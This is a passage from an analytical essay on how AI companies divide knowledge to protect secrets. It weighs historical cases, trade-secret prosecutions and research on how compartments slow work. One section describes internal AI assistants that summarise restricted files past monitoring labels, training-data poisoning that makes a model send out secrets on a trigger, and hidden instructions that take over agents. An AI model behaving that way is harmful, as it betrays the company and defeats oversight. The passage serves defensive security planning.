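Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different recipients. Pakistan and Libya drew on the same stolen centrifuge technology. Pakistan succeeded with the help of Khan himself, his contacts among European suppliers, and scientists who could spend years on the problem. Libya bought parts, centrifuge drawings and bomb drawings from Khan's network, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Kemp attributes Libya's failure to its own political and bureaucratic institutions. The contrast is what one would expect if documents are most useful to people who could nearly have managed without them, though the two countries differ in too many ways for it to prove this.

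The kind of know-how matters as well. Cocks's method required no workshop or manual skill. A competent mathematician who read one page about it could have checked it the same afternoon, so a leak would have transferred nearly everything. The method was also easy to rediscover for the same reason. MacKenzie and Spinardi found a similar difference within weapons design. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb made that step faster than the United States had, and the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought written knowledge was more useful for that step than for the first atomic bomb.

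On this evidence, the case for secrecy is strongest when the work takes long practice and the likely recipients are unskilled or in hiding. Compartments may then add years to the delay that the difficulty of the work already causes. They achieve less when the secret is a short idea in a field full of able people, as GCHQ's was. Even then they can sometimes succeed if rivals make a mistake and nobody corrects it, as happened with the carbon measurement.

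The protection that tacit knowledge gives also weakens over time. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that computers had taken over calculations that once required rooms full of people, and that a country could buy equipment it would earlier have had to invent. Kemp's history of the centrifuge describes the same change at a later stage. Even without new leaks, a secret that was safe in 1960 because few countries had the skill to use it could be within reach of most countries by 1990.

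## How does frontier AI know-how reach rivals?

An AI company's know-how can reach rivals through departing employees, copied files or conversation, and companies publish some of it themselves. Rivals can also train their own models on a product's answers, study the product for clues, or reach the same result unaided. Dividing knowledge inside the company limits how much escapes through departures, theft and conversation, because each can expose only what one person or account could access, but it does little about the other routes.

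| Route | What compartments can do |
|---|---|
| Staff changing employers | Limit how many secrets each leaver knows, but not their general skill |
| Theft of files | Limit what one insider or one stolen account can copy |
| Conversation and eavesdropping | Limit what most staff can reveal, but not what leaders discuss |
| Publication | Very little, because the company decides what to publish |
| Distillation | Nothing, because it needs only the product's answers |
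| Study of a released model | Nothing, because the clues are in the product |
| Independent discovery | Nothing, beyond keeping back hints that would help a rival |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain an algorithmic insight without permission, grouped into nine categories. The specialists they consulted consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job applicants, former employees and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation. This ranking applies to the category as a whole, so bribery, for example, is not necessarily more dangerous than every other method. The specialists also judged that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could use several methods that succeed mainly because the company has been careless, including tricking staff, using exposed passwords and exploiting former employees.

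### Engineers who change employers

In 2025 eight employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI sued OpenAI that September, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to take confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it pointed to the departures but not to misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

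xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one senior engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting. As Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts, xAI claimed that OpenAI was lagging in training techniques that Li understood. Lin dismissed this version permanently in June. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a different ruling could make them liable whenever they did so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is also suing Li, who denies wrongdoing, and that case was still active in June.

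Lin ruled on OpenAI's conduct, so her decisions don't establish how much know-how the eight employees took with them. The decisions do suggest that courts will give a company little help when its engineers describe their work to a competitor. California, where many leading AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a rival.

That leaves compartments as one of the few protections against departing staff, though a partial one. An engineer who has seen only one secret training method can describe only that one in a job interview, but compartments can't keep engineers from knowing the methods they develop themselves. Compartments also restrict senior people the least, and The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that all 11 of xAI's original co-founders have left.

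### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, produced an unusually detailed account of how an insider takes files. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training AI models. In May 2022, while talking to a Beijing start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, he began moving his notes out of the company.

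According to the news magazine The Wire China, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said about 2,400 of them contained trade secrets.

Google had software that tracked uploads, but it recorded six million events a day and relied on clues such as a document's author and original folder, which copying and pasting removed. Google noticed 66 suspicious files in early December 2023. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time and had asked an intern in California to swipe his badge so that he would seem to be in the office. About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the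 company about a pitch he had given to investors in Beijing, and it discovered how much he had taken only after that tip.

Google seems to have divided little of this information. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also said some documents had no confidentiality notice and some of the information was already in patents. The lawyers had reason to stress this, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The jury still convicted Ding of theft, so it evidently thought Google had met that standard, which is much less strict than a need-to-know rule. Even at the lowest leak rate Grimes estimated, a group of 160,000 would have a 47% chance of at least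 one leak in a year.

Stricter compartments would have reduced what Ding could take, but he would still have had access to a lot. He worked on Google's own chips and on those it bought from Nvidia, so he needed some of the documents for his job. Google did restrict others. According to its logs, two days after he resigned he tried to open a series of internal documents and could not open some of them.

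In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15, according to the US Department of Justice. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria found that the theft had been "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret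 AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing.

The case is weaker evidence that any know-how reached a rival. Prosecutors did not show that Ding sent the files to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate even part of Google's system. Before the thefts, a recruiter had told Ding that one Chinese company worried Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google built so much of its own infrastructure. In RAND's terms, some of what Ding knew had low transferability.

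When the start-up's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Trade-secret law can also cover what people remember, as it did when Botticella tried to leave Bimbo. However, a company making that claim has no upload logs to show a court.

### Talk, and a hidden recorder

Some know-how leaks without any theft. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, talks regularly to people inside the AI companies. According to *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, most reveal only what their employer would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, because some companies follow rumours about their competitors closely.

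Compartments reduce what each talkative person can give away, though perhaps not by much at present. Buck and Anders guess that, even with existing compartments, a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. This is one informed impression, but if it is right, many employees could still tell a rival a great deal.

Eavesdropping can bypass compartments completely by letting someone hear discussions they could never have attended. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an OpenAI executive conference room in San Francisco. The law presumes him innocent.

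According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Leaders often used the room to discuss confidential research and product plans, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend their meetings.

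Nobody has established that the recorder captured a conversation. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. Alfozan faces one charge under the federal wiretapping law, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets. AsiaOne reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

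If the allegations are true, OpenAI's access rules worked as intended, since an engineer who wanted to know what executives discussed could not simply walk in and listen. But executives have to combine information from many projects, which made the room where they met an obvious target. A company has to protect such a room with searches, cameras and soundproofing. OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was placed there, although cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September.

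### Assistants that can search everything

About six weeks before staff found the recorder, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent that OpenAI provides for its employees which meeting rooms could hold six or more people and where outside partners usually met, Gioino writes, citing court documents. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

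Perhaps none of this information was in a restricted compartment, and a patient employee might have found it by hand. But a search tool can gather scattered facts in minutes, which can help someone plan an attack. The tool also records the questions people ask, so the FBI could quote them. OpenAI has not said whether the questions triggered an alert at the time.

An AI assistant that can search restricted files creates a more serious problem. A typical system copies a company's code, documents and chat messages into an index. When an employee asks a question, it finds the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. If the system searches with an account that can read everything, every employee who uses it has access to several compartments at once.

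Dr. Chen, the imaginary researcher who isn't allowed to read the ALPINE team's training recipe, could innocently ask the assistant why one mix of data trains a model more efficiently than another. The assistant might answer by explaining the recipe in new words, without the labels that monitoring software looks for. Ding had to paste thousands of pages into his notes to remove such clues, but an assistant removes them every time it summarizes a document.

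Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security specialists at the leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about the security risks of AI systems used inside those companies, such as coding assistants with broad access to company code and systems that automate research. They also warn that someone could tamper with a model's training data so that it gathers or sends out secrets in response to a particular trigger. This would give the attacker access to whatever the model can read, much like recruiting an insider.

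Isolating each agent would reduce the danger. The company would give an agent only the permissions of the person it works for, and preferably only those the task requires. The system should check permissions before it searches, because a model that has already read a restricted file can reveal its contents in an answer. Each agent would work in a separate environment with temporary passwords, and the company would erase its memory when the task ended. Agents in different compartments could not message each other or share notes, and anything that crossed a boundary would need the same approval as a request from Dr. Chen.

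Giving each compartment its own agent makes losing everything less likely but losing something more likely. Suppose a company has five compartments, and an intruder has a 10% chance each year of taking over any given agent. If one agent serves all five compartments, the company has a 10% chance each year of losing everything. If each compartment has its own agent and the takeovers are independent, the chance of losing all five parts falls to one in 100,000, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 41% because there are five agents to attack.

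The takeovers might not be independent, though. If all five agents run on the same model, a hidden instruction that takes over one will probably take over the others. Isolation also cannot remove what a model has already learned. If a company trains its coding assistant on all its code, the assistant may suggest ALPINE's techniques to people who never had permission to open ALPINE's files. To prevent this, the company would have to leave the most sensitive code out of the training data or train a separate version for each compartment.

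### What companies give away themselves

Many of the most important AI techniques have spread through publication, including the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017. A company can stop its own staff from publishing, but not its competitors' staff. According to Buck and Anders, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew how to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the result in March 2022. After that, keeping the method secret no longer helped either company, however well they had guarded it.

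When a company sells access to a model, rivals can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. They can do this without learning how the developers produced those abilities. Companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, limiting how many questions customers can ask, or hiding the model's reasoning steps. When OpenAI released o1, it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

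Outsiders can also study the model itself. They learn most from open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Buck and Anders think these models reveal many of the aspects of training that safety researchers care about, although developers keep some details secret, such as the mix of training data. Buck and Anders expect closed models to become harder to study as companies sell finished applications, such as coding agents, instead of direct access to the underlying model.

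### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 gives a rough measure of how long one of these secrets lasted. An early version, known as Q*, existed by November 2023. OpenAI restricted the project to selected employees and released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and published the finished model, R1, in January 2025, with a paper explaining its training.

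| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From Q* to the o1 preview | At least 10 months |
| From the o1 preview to DeepSeek's preview | 10 weeks |
| From the o1 preview to the R1 paper | A little over 4 months |

OpenAI therefore had the method for at least 14 months before anyone published a detailed account of a comparable one. The tent can explain only part of that delay, because DeepSeek might have needed most of that time even if OpenAI had let all its employees discuss the project. DeepSeek may also have begun its own work on reasoning before September 2024, so the four months do not measure how long R1 took to develop.

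Some evidence suggests that secrecy worked during the first ten months. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the approach. But once OpenAI began selling o1, the approach was no longer secret, and DeepSeek only had to work out how to do it.

DeepSeek was also an unusually capable recipient. It reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model from which it developed R1, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. They attribute its success partly to technical innovations and partly to distillation from reasoning models. If OpenAI was right to suspect that DeepSeek had used its models, R1 is a poor example of purely independent discovery. Whether or not OpenAI was right,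 the know-how spread by routes that a tent cannot block.

Commercial pressure has shortened how long companies hold back new models. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Buck and Anders observe that companies now tend to release a model soon after training and testing it, and doubt that OpenAI could wait that long today. If a technique is visible in the product, compartments can therefore protect it only briefly. This could change if one company gets far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research.

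### How much is there to steal?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding algorithmic secrets in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more computing power does, and that AI companies were developing the key ideas behind future systems while barely protecting them. He thought keeping those ideas from China could give American companies an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times more computing power.

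Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have many such secrets. Their main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though the open-weight developers have less computing power and worse data. Buck's best guess is that working at a leading AI company would be about as informative as seeing public information and rumours 2.5 months early. The employees Buck asked gave similar answers, but nobody has done a proper survey. The estimate concerns information that helps make AI safe, so it might leave out details that would be very useful to a competitor.

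How far open models lag behind closed ones is also uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. Neither estimate shows how much of the lag is due to secrecy, because open developers also differ from closed ones in money, chips and data. And as Buck and Anders acknowledge, open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation, so their developers may be further behind in know-how than the models' performance suggests.

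*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to separate the effects of technique and computing power. Differences in training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance among the most capable models, but developers' own techniques mattered considerably more among less capable ones. These results support Redwood's view, but a comparison of finished models would miss a new idea that one company was still keeping secret.

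The two sides are also measuring different things. If algorithms improve about threefold a year, a 2.5-month lead is equivalent to having roughly 26% more computing power. A tenfold advantage would require a lead of about two years, and a hundredfold advantage about four. Nothing in the recent record suggests that a company can keep general techniques secret for that long. But Aschenbrenner was writing about future breakthroughs, and a single one could bring a larger gain than a year of ordinary progress.

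Buck and Anders partly agree with him about the future. They expect insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term, but think it may grow much larger once AI systems greatly speed up AI research. Two months would then bring far more progress than they do now, and the leading company would have less reason to release its models. That is a reason to prepare compartments early, even if most of today's secrets would not justify strict ones.

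### Two companies and the same field of mathematics

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 show how much can become known even when a method stays secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to switch to newer encryption immediately, and referred to recent discoveries. The Financial Times reported the next day that the two AI companies were involved, and both confirmed it on 5 December, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

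By then, outsiders knew that the weaknesses were mathematical and that unreleased AI models had helped to find them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. This would have helped a rival, who would have learned that the search was worth making and roughly where to look. The governments could hardly have avoided giving these hints, since they had to explain why everyone should change their encryption so quickly.

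Withholding the rest also caused problems. Neither the companies nor the US government would name the affected algorithms or say whether the weaknesses broke them or only made them less secure. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed. Some people feared that widely used encryption had collapsed and that banks would be exposed within days. The companies then stated that there was no immediate threat to the public.

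Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, which is probably why Anthropic was less open about them.

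In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies benefit from this argument, which supports letting them continue. Their own experience is some evidence for it, since both made their discoveries within a few months. But they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and two American companies that hire from the same pool and test similarly capable models are not a random sample of the world's researchers.

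GCHQ's lead over outside academics in public-key cryptography lasted between two and six years. Outsiders can't calculate the equivalent gap for the 2026 findings because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates. If the second company was only days behind the first, a third could follow soon, however well the first two keep the secret.

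## What does dividing knowledge cost research?

Compartments slow down a company's own researchers as well as its rivals, and a company that loses more time this way than its rivals do would be better off with fewer secrets. The people who built the atomic bomb argued during the war about how much compartments slowed their work, and the question is still unsettled. Later studies of patents, scientific journals and problem-solving groups have measured parts of this effect, and some found that keeping people apart can help.

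### Szilard's list of delays

One of the most detailed complaints came from Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped start the American work on uranium and later joined the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. His *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) set out what he wanted to tell Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research.

In his main example, two groups at Columbia University could no longer talk freely to each other from the autumn of 1940. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium splits, while Harold Urey was working on ways to separate uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs. One group had the measurements and the other understood separation, but neither realized that separated uranium-235 would make a small, light bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with each other, realized this, and their government told Washington in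 mid-1941.

The rules also discouraged people. Szilard had discussed ideas for a uranium centrifuge with Urey, but under the contracts of November 1940 he and Fermi could no longer learn about the centrifuge work. Szilard was so disheartened that he never wrote up measurements of uranium-235 he had made in 1939. He thought those figures could have led the Columbia scientists to the small bomb themselves.

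Szilard also said that nobody told him Urey's project had a supply of uranium tetrafluoride, so he could not try a cheaper way of turning it into metal until mid-1942. In January 1942, officials told him to stop talking to the physicist Edward Teller, who did not yet have a clearance. He blamed that ban for a six-month delay in realizing how pure the project's plutonium had to be.

He gave a length for only one delay caused by compartments, six months, and gave no total for the whole project. He also complained of four months lost on an unsuitable engineering contractor and five on moving an experimental reactor to Tennessee, but he blamed those delays on administrators who overrode the scientists. He thought the largest loss was impossible to measure because it consisted of methods that nobody had invented. Physicists outside the enrichment projects did not know enough about them to think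 of anything better.

Szilard also described a "question-answer game" between the Chicago scientists and DuPont, the company building the plutonium reactors. If the scientists were asked only what distance between reactors would be safe, they would assume the worst and say ten miles. If they had been asked about the whole problem, they would have weighed safety against the waste of men, materials and time. Dr. Chen, the researcher in RAND's example, could have the same trouble when she asks another team for a summary, because the team might answer her question exactly without either side noticing that she should have asked a different one.

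Szilard was hardly neutral, and several of his judgements were wrong. He gave the reactors and one of the main enrichment plants little better than even odds of working, but they all worked. DuPont's engineers had added about 500 fuel channels to the scientists' design, and the first reactor needed them when a by-product of fission began absorbing its neutrons. Szilard also wrote that no scientist in history had betrayed his government's trust in wartime, but Klaus Fuchs was in New York at the time, passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

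That last mistake made him underrate the benefits of compartments, but it does not undermine his report of their costs, which he had seen himself. He did have to assume that people who were free to talk would have made the right connections, and the British case suggests that they sometimes would.

### Condon's resignation and Groves's answer

Edward Condon, a physicist from the electrical company Westinghouse, joined Los Alamos in 1943 and resigned within six weeks. According to *Edward Condon*, the final quarrel began when General Groves objected to Oppenheimer discussing the work with Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory. Condon wrote in his resignation letter that the security measures worried him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective, and would be more useful at Westinghouse.

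Edward Condon, an experienced physicist, left Los Alamos but continued to work on the war effort. Weiner's (1968) interview with him, *Edward Condon*, records that he led the theoretical section of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley from August 1943 to 1945. His case is good evidence that secrecy can drive people away from a particular laboratory, though he disliked the censored mail and the isolation as well as the compartments.

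John Manley, a physicist who stayed, had a more practical complaint. Groves had restricted what Los Alamos could learn about production elsewhere, and in 1943 he asked Manley for a list of questions the laboratory needed answered. In a letter reprinted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Manley replied that nobody could think of all the relevant questions in advance. For example, the laboratory could not sensibly divide a small amount of plutonium among its experiments without knowing when more would arrive and how much. It also could not say how much polonium it wanted, because plutonium might do the same job and the choice depended on what each cost to produce.

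Groves believed that compartments kept people working on their own tasks, but in 1946 he agreed before a Senate committee that scientists do better work when they know more about their own and related fields. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes his testimony that, by withholding information from a scientist, the Army was "decreasing, perhaps in some instances, his ability to do his best work", though Groves thought military security mattered more.

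Groves was also not responsible for most of the losses that Szilard could date. The failure to see that a small bomb was possible, the late start on uranium metal and the ban on talking to Teller all came before Groves took over in September 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center traces the requirement for strict compartments to June 1940. These losses are evidence against compartments in general, but they don't show that Groves's version was as harmful.

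His defenders can point to Los Alamos, where, as Goldberg notes, scientists designed and made the weapons almost from scratch in less than three years. That shows a heavily compartmentalized project can move fast with enough money and talent. But Los Alamos was fairly open inside, with a weekly colloquium for its scientists. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* adds that the project employed most of the world's leading experts in the field, so information could still flow among the people best able to use it. A company that employs only a small share of the world's AI researchers can't count on the same flow of information.

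Nobody can check either side's estimate directly, because there was no second Manhattan Project with the same people and looser rules. Adding up individual delays doesn't work either, because a delay in one part of the project may not have delayed the bomb. If physicists had learned six months earlier how pure plutonium had to be, but the reactors had still produced none until late 1944, the bomb might have been ready on the same day.

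### Patents, journals and a programming contest

Economists have looked for cases in which only some researchers had to keep their work secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders barred the patent office from granting the patents and the inventors from disclosing their ideas or filing for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

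Gross found that the affected companies moved their patenting away from the kinds of technology that had drawn secrecy orders, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use and later inventions that built on the secret ones, with most of the lost progress in the sensitive fields. But they appear to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended.

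Dividing knowledge inside a company would probably have smaller effects than wartime patent secrecy did. A wartime inventor went years without the patent and also lost the chance to discuss the idea, and losing the patent might be enough to make a company leave a field. An AI company that hides a training method from half its staff can still profit from the method.

The First World War offers a way to test the effect of losing access to research without losing patents. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies largely stopped receiving each other's work, and a boycott kept German scientists out of many international meetings into the 1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with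 those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison removes much of the effect of its general disruption.

Afterwards, scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

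This is a problem for anyone designing compartments, because the most valuable insights are the ones a company most wants to restrict. If AI research is similar, hiding a company's few best methods from its own staff could harm research more than hiding a much larger number of ordinary ones. The comparison isn't exact, since the war cut scientists off from whole countries, while people in a compartment can usually still talk to their own team and read everything published.

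Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani (2015) ran an experiment closer to conditions inside a company. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* describes a contest in which 733 people tried to write better software for a problem in computational biology. Some participants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while others worked in secret until the end.

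Fewer people took part under open disclosure, and they put in less effort, but their solutions were better on average because they concentrated on the approaches that were already working. Under secrecy, participants tried a wider range of methods, and the quality of their solutions varied more.

Part of the difference in effort came from competition. A contestant has little reason to work hard on something a rival can copy the next day. Salaried employees care less about being copied, though they may still want credit or promotion. The software was also scored automatically, so everyone could see which approach was ahead. In research without such a score, people have less information for deciding what to copy.

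### When less contact helps

A group whose members see everything may settle too early on the first good idea. Suppose five teams can each try one approach to a hard problem, and each approach has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If all five teams copy whichever approach looks best after a month, their chance of success may be only 30%.

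David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) studied this effect with a computer simulation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Their simulated problem-solvers either copied a better solution from someone they were connected to or tried a small change to their own. On complicated problems, groups in which information spread quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone converged on a decent solution that no small change could improve. When information spread slowly, different parts of the group kept working on different solutions for longer, and some of those turned out to be better.

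In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) reached a similar result by simulating scientists who choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. If everyone sees every result, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Scientists with fewer contacts reach agreement more slowly but are more often right. Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

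In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the conditions of Zollman's model and found that limited contact clearly helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two methods were nearly equal or each experiment was small. When the evidence was clearer, more contact did little harm and brought agreement sooner.

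Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*, by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), volunteers combined ingredients into a remedy for an imaginary virus. The best remedies required discoveries from more than one line of development. In fully connected groups, where everyone could see everyone else's work, people copied the most successful member and ended up on the same line. Partly connected groups kept several lines going and produced complex remedies that the fully connected groups never found.

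Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) found the opposite in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*. They ran 256 games in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape for the richest place to drill for oil. Each player could see the results of a few others. They designed the landscape to suit slow communication, with one high peak that was hard to find and many lower ones that could distract players. Groups whose connections spread information quickly still did better. The players copied less mechanically than the simulated problem-solvers had, and enough of them kept exploring after someone found a good spot.

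The findings of both experiments can be right because the tasks differed. In Derex and Boyd's task, a group would later need results from a line of work that looked inferior, so it had to keep pursuing that line. In the oil game, one player could find the peak alone, and after that all that mattered was how quickly the others heard of it. Limited contact helps most when the option that looks best early on is misleading, people copy it readily, and the group has time to wait for something better.

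None of this gives much support to strict need-to-know. In all these models and experiments everyone works on the same problem, so separation produces rival attempts at it. A company's compartments usually separate people who work on different parts of a problem, such as the data and the training method, which produces no variety. In the case of Szilard, Fermi and Urey at Columbia, each side held facts that the other needed, rather than a competing design, and keeping them apart meant that nobody combined those facts. The Manhattan Project did pursue several enrichment methods at once, but that was because Groves and his colleagues paid for several, which they could have done without forbidding the teams to talk.

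Variety is also useful only if the groups eventually share what they have found. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, somebody had to carry discoveries from one line to another. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer (2018) tested the timing of sharing in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, using groups of three who solved route-planning puzzles. Groups that saw each other's answers only at intervals found the best routes about as often as people working alone, and their average answers were about as good as those of groups in constant contact. An AI company could copy this by letting two teams work on the same problem separately for a month and then compare notes, but a permanent compartment would prevent them from comparing notes.

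### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tried a broad form of secrecy. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI feared that work meant to make AI safer might also help others build more powerful systems. Soares also wanted researchers to think freely, without having to ask whether each idea would be safe to publish.

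Keeping all results private saves the time it would take to decide which ones are dangerous. But it also hides harmless results that outsiders could have corrected or built on. It makes hiring harder too, because an institute that publishes little has less to show a researcher who is considering joining.

MIRI had started the secret projects before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, wrote in *My Experience at and Around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that she learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects during that period. She wrote that managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

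An arrangement like this depends on one person noticing every useful connection. Ten projects make 45 possible pairs, and the executive would have to understand all ten well enough to see which pairs are usefully connected. Two researchers can often work that out in a few minutes over lunch. Taylor's account is one person's recollection, written four years later, and others who knew MIRI disputed parts of her wider account.

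In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI's Malo Bourgon wrote that the research had largely failed, in the sense that the institute's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Secrecy may not have been to blame, since the problems were very hard and much openly published research on them has also stalled. But outsiders could examine little of the work, so they could not tell whether the ideas were poor or whether good ideas had lacked criticism.

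### What strict security might cost an AI company

Forecasts of how much research would slow at the large AI companies are mostly informed guesses. RAND's specialists expected its two highest levels of protection to fundamentally change how a company works, but they did not estimate how much time it would lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants much stricter security, used a 10% slowdown as an illustration in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that this could be deadly for a company racing against others, but that the United States would be better off if every American company accepted it, because 90% of the progress kept secret is worth more to a country than all of it if a rival gets it too.

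A company working at 90% of its former speed loses about 1.2 months of progress a year, or 2.4 months over two years. That is about as much as the advantage Buck, the Redwood researcher, thought insiders had over a well-informed outsider. Neither figure is a measurement, but if both were right, security that strict would have to protect an advantage that would otherwise disappear completely just to roughly offset two years of delay.

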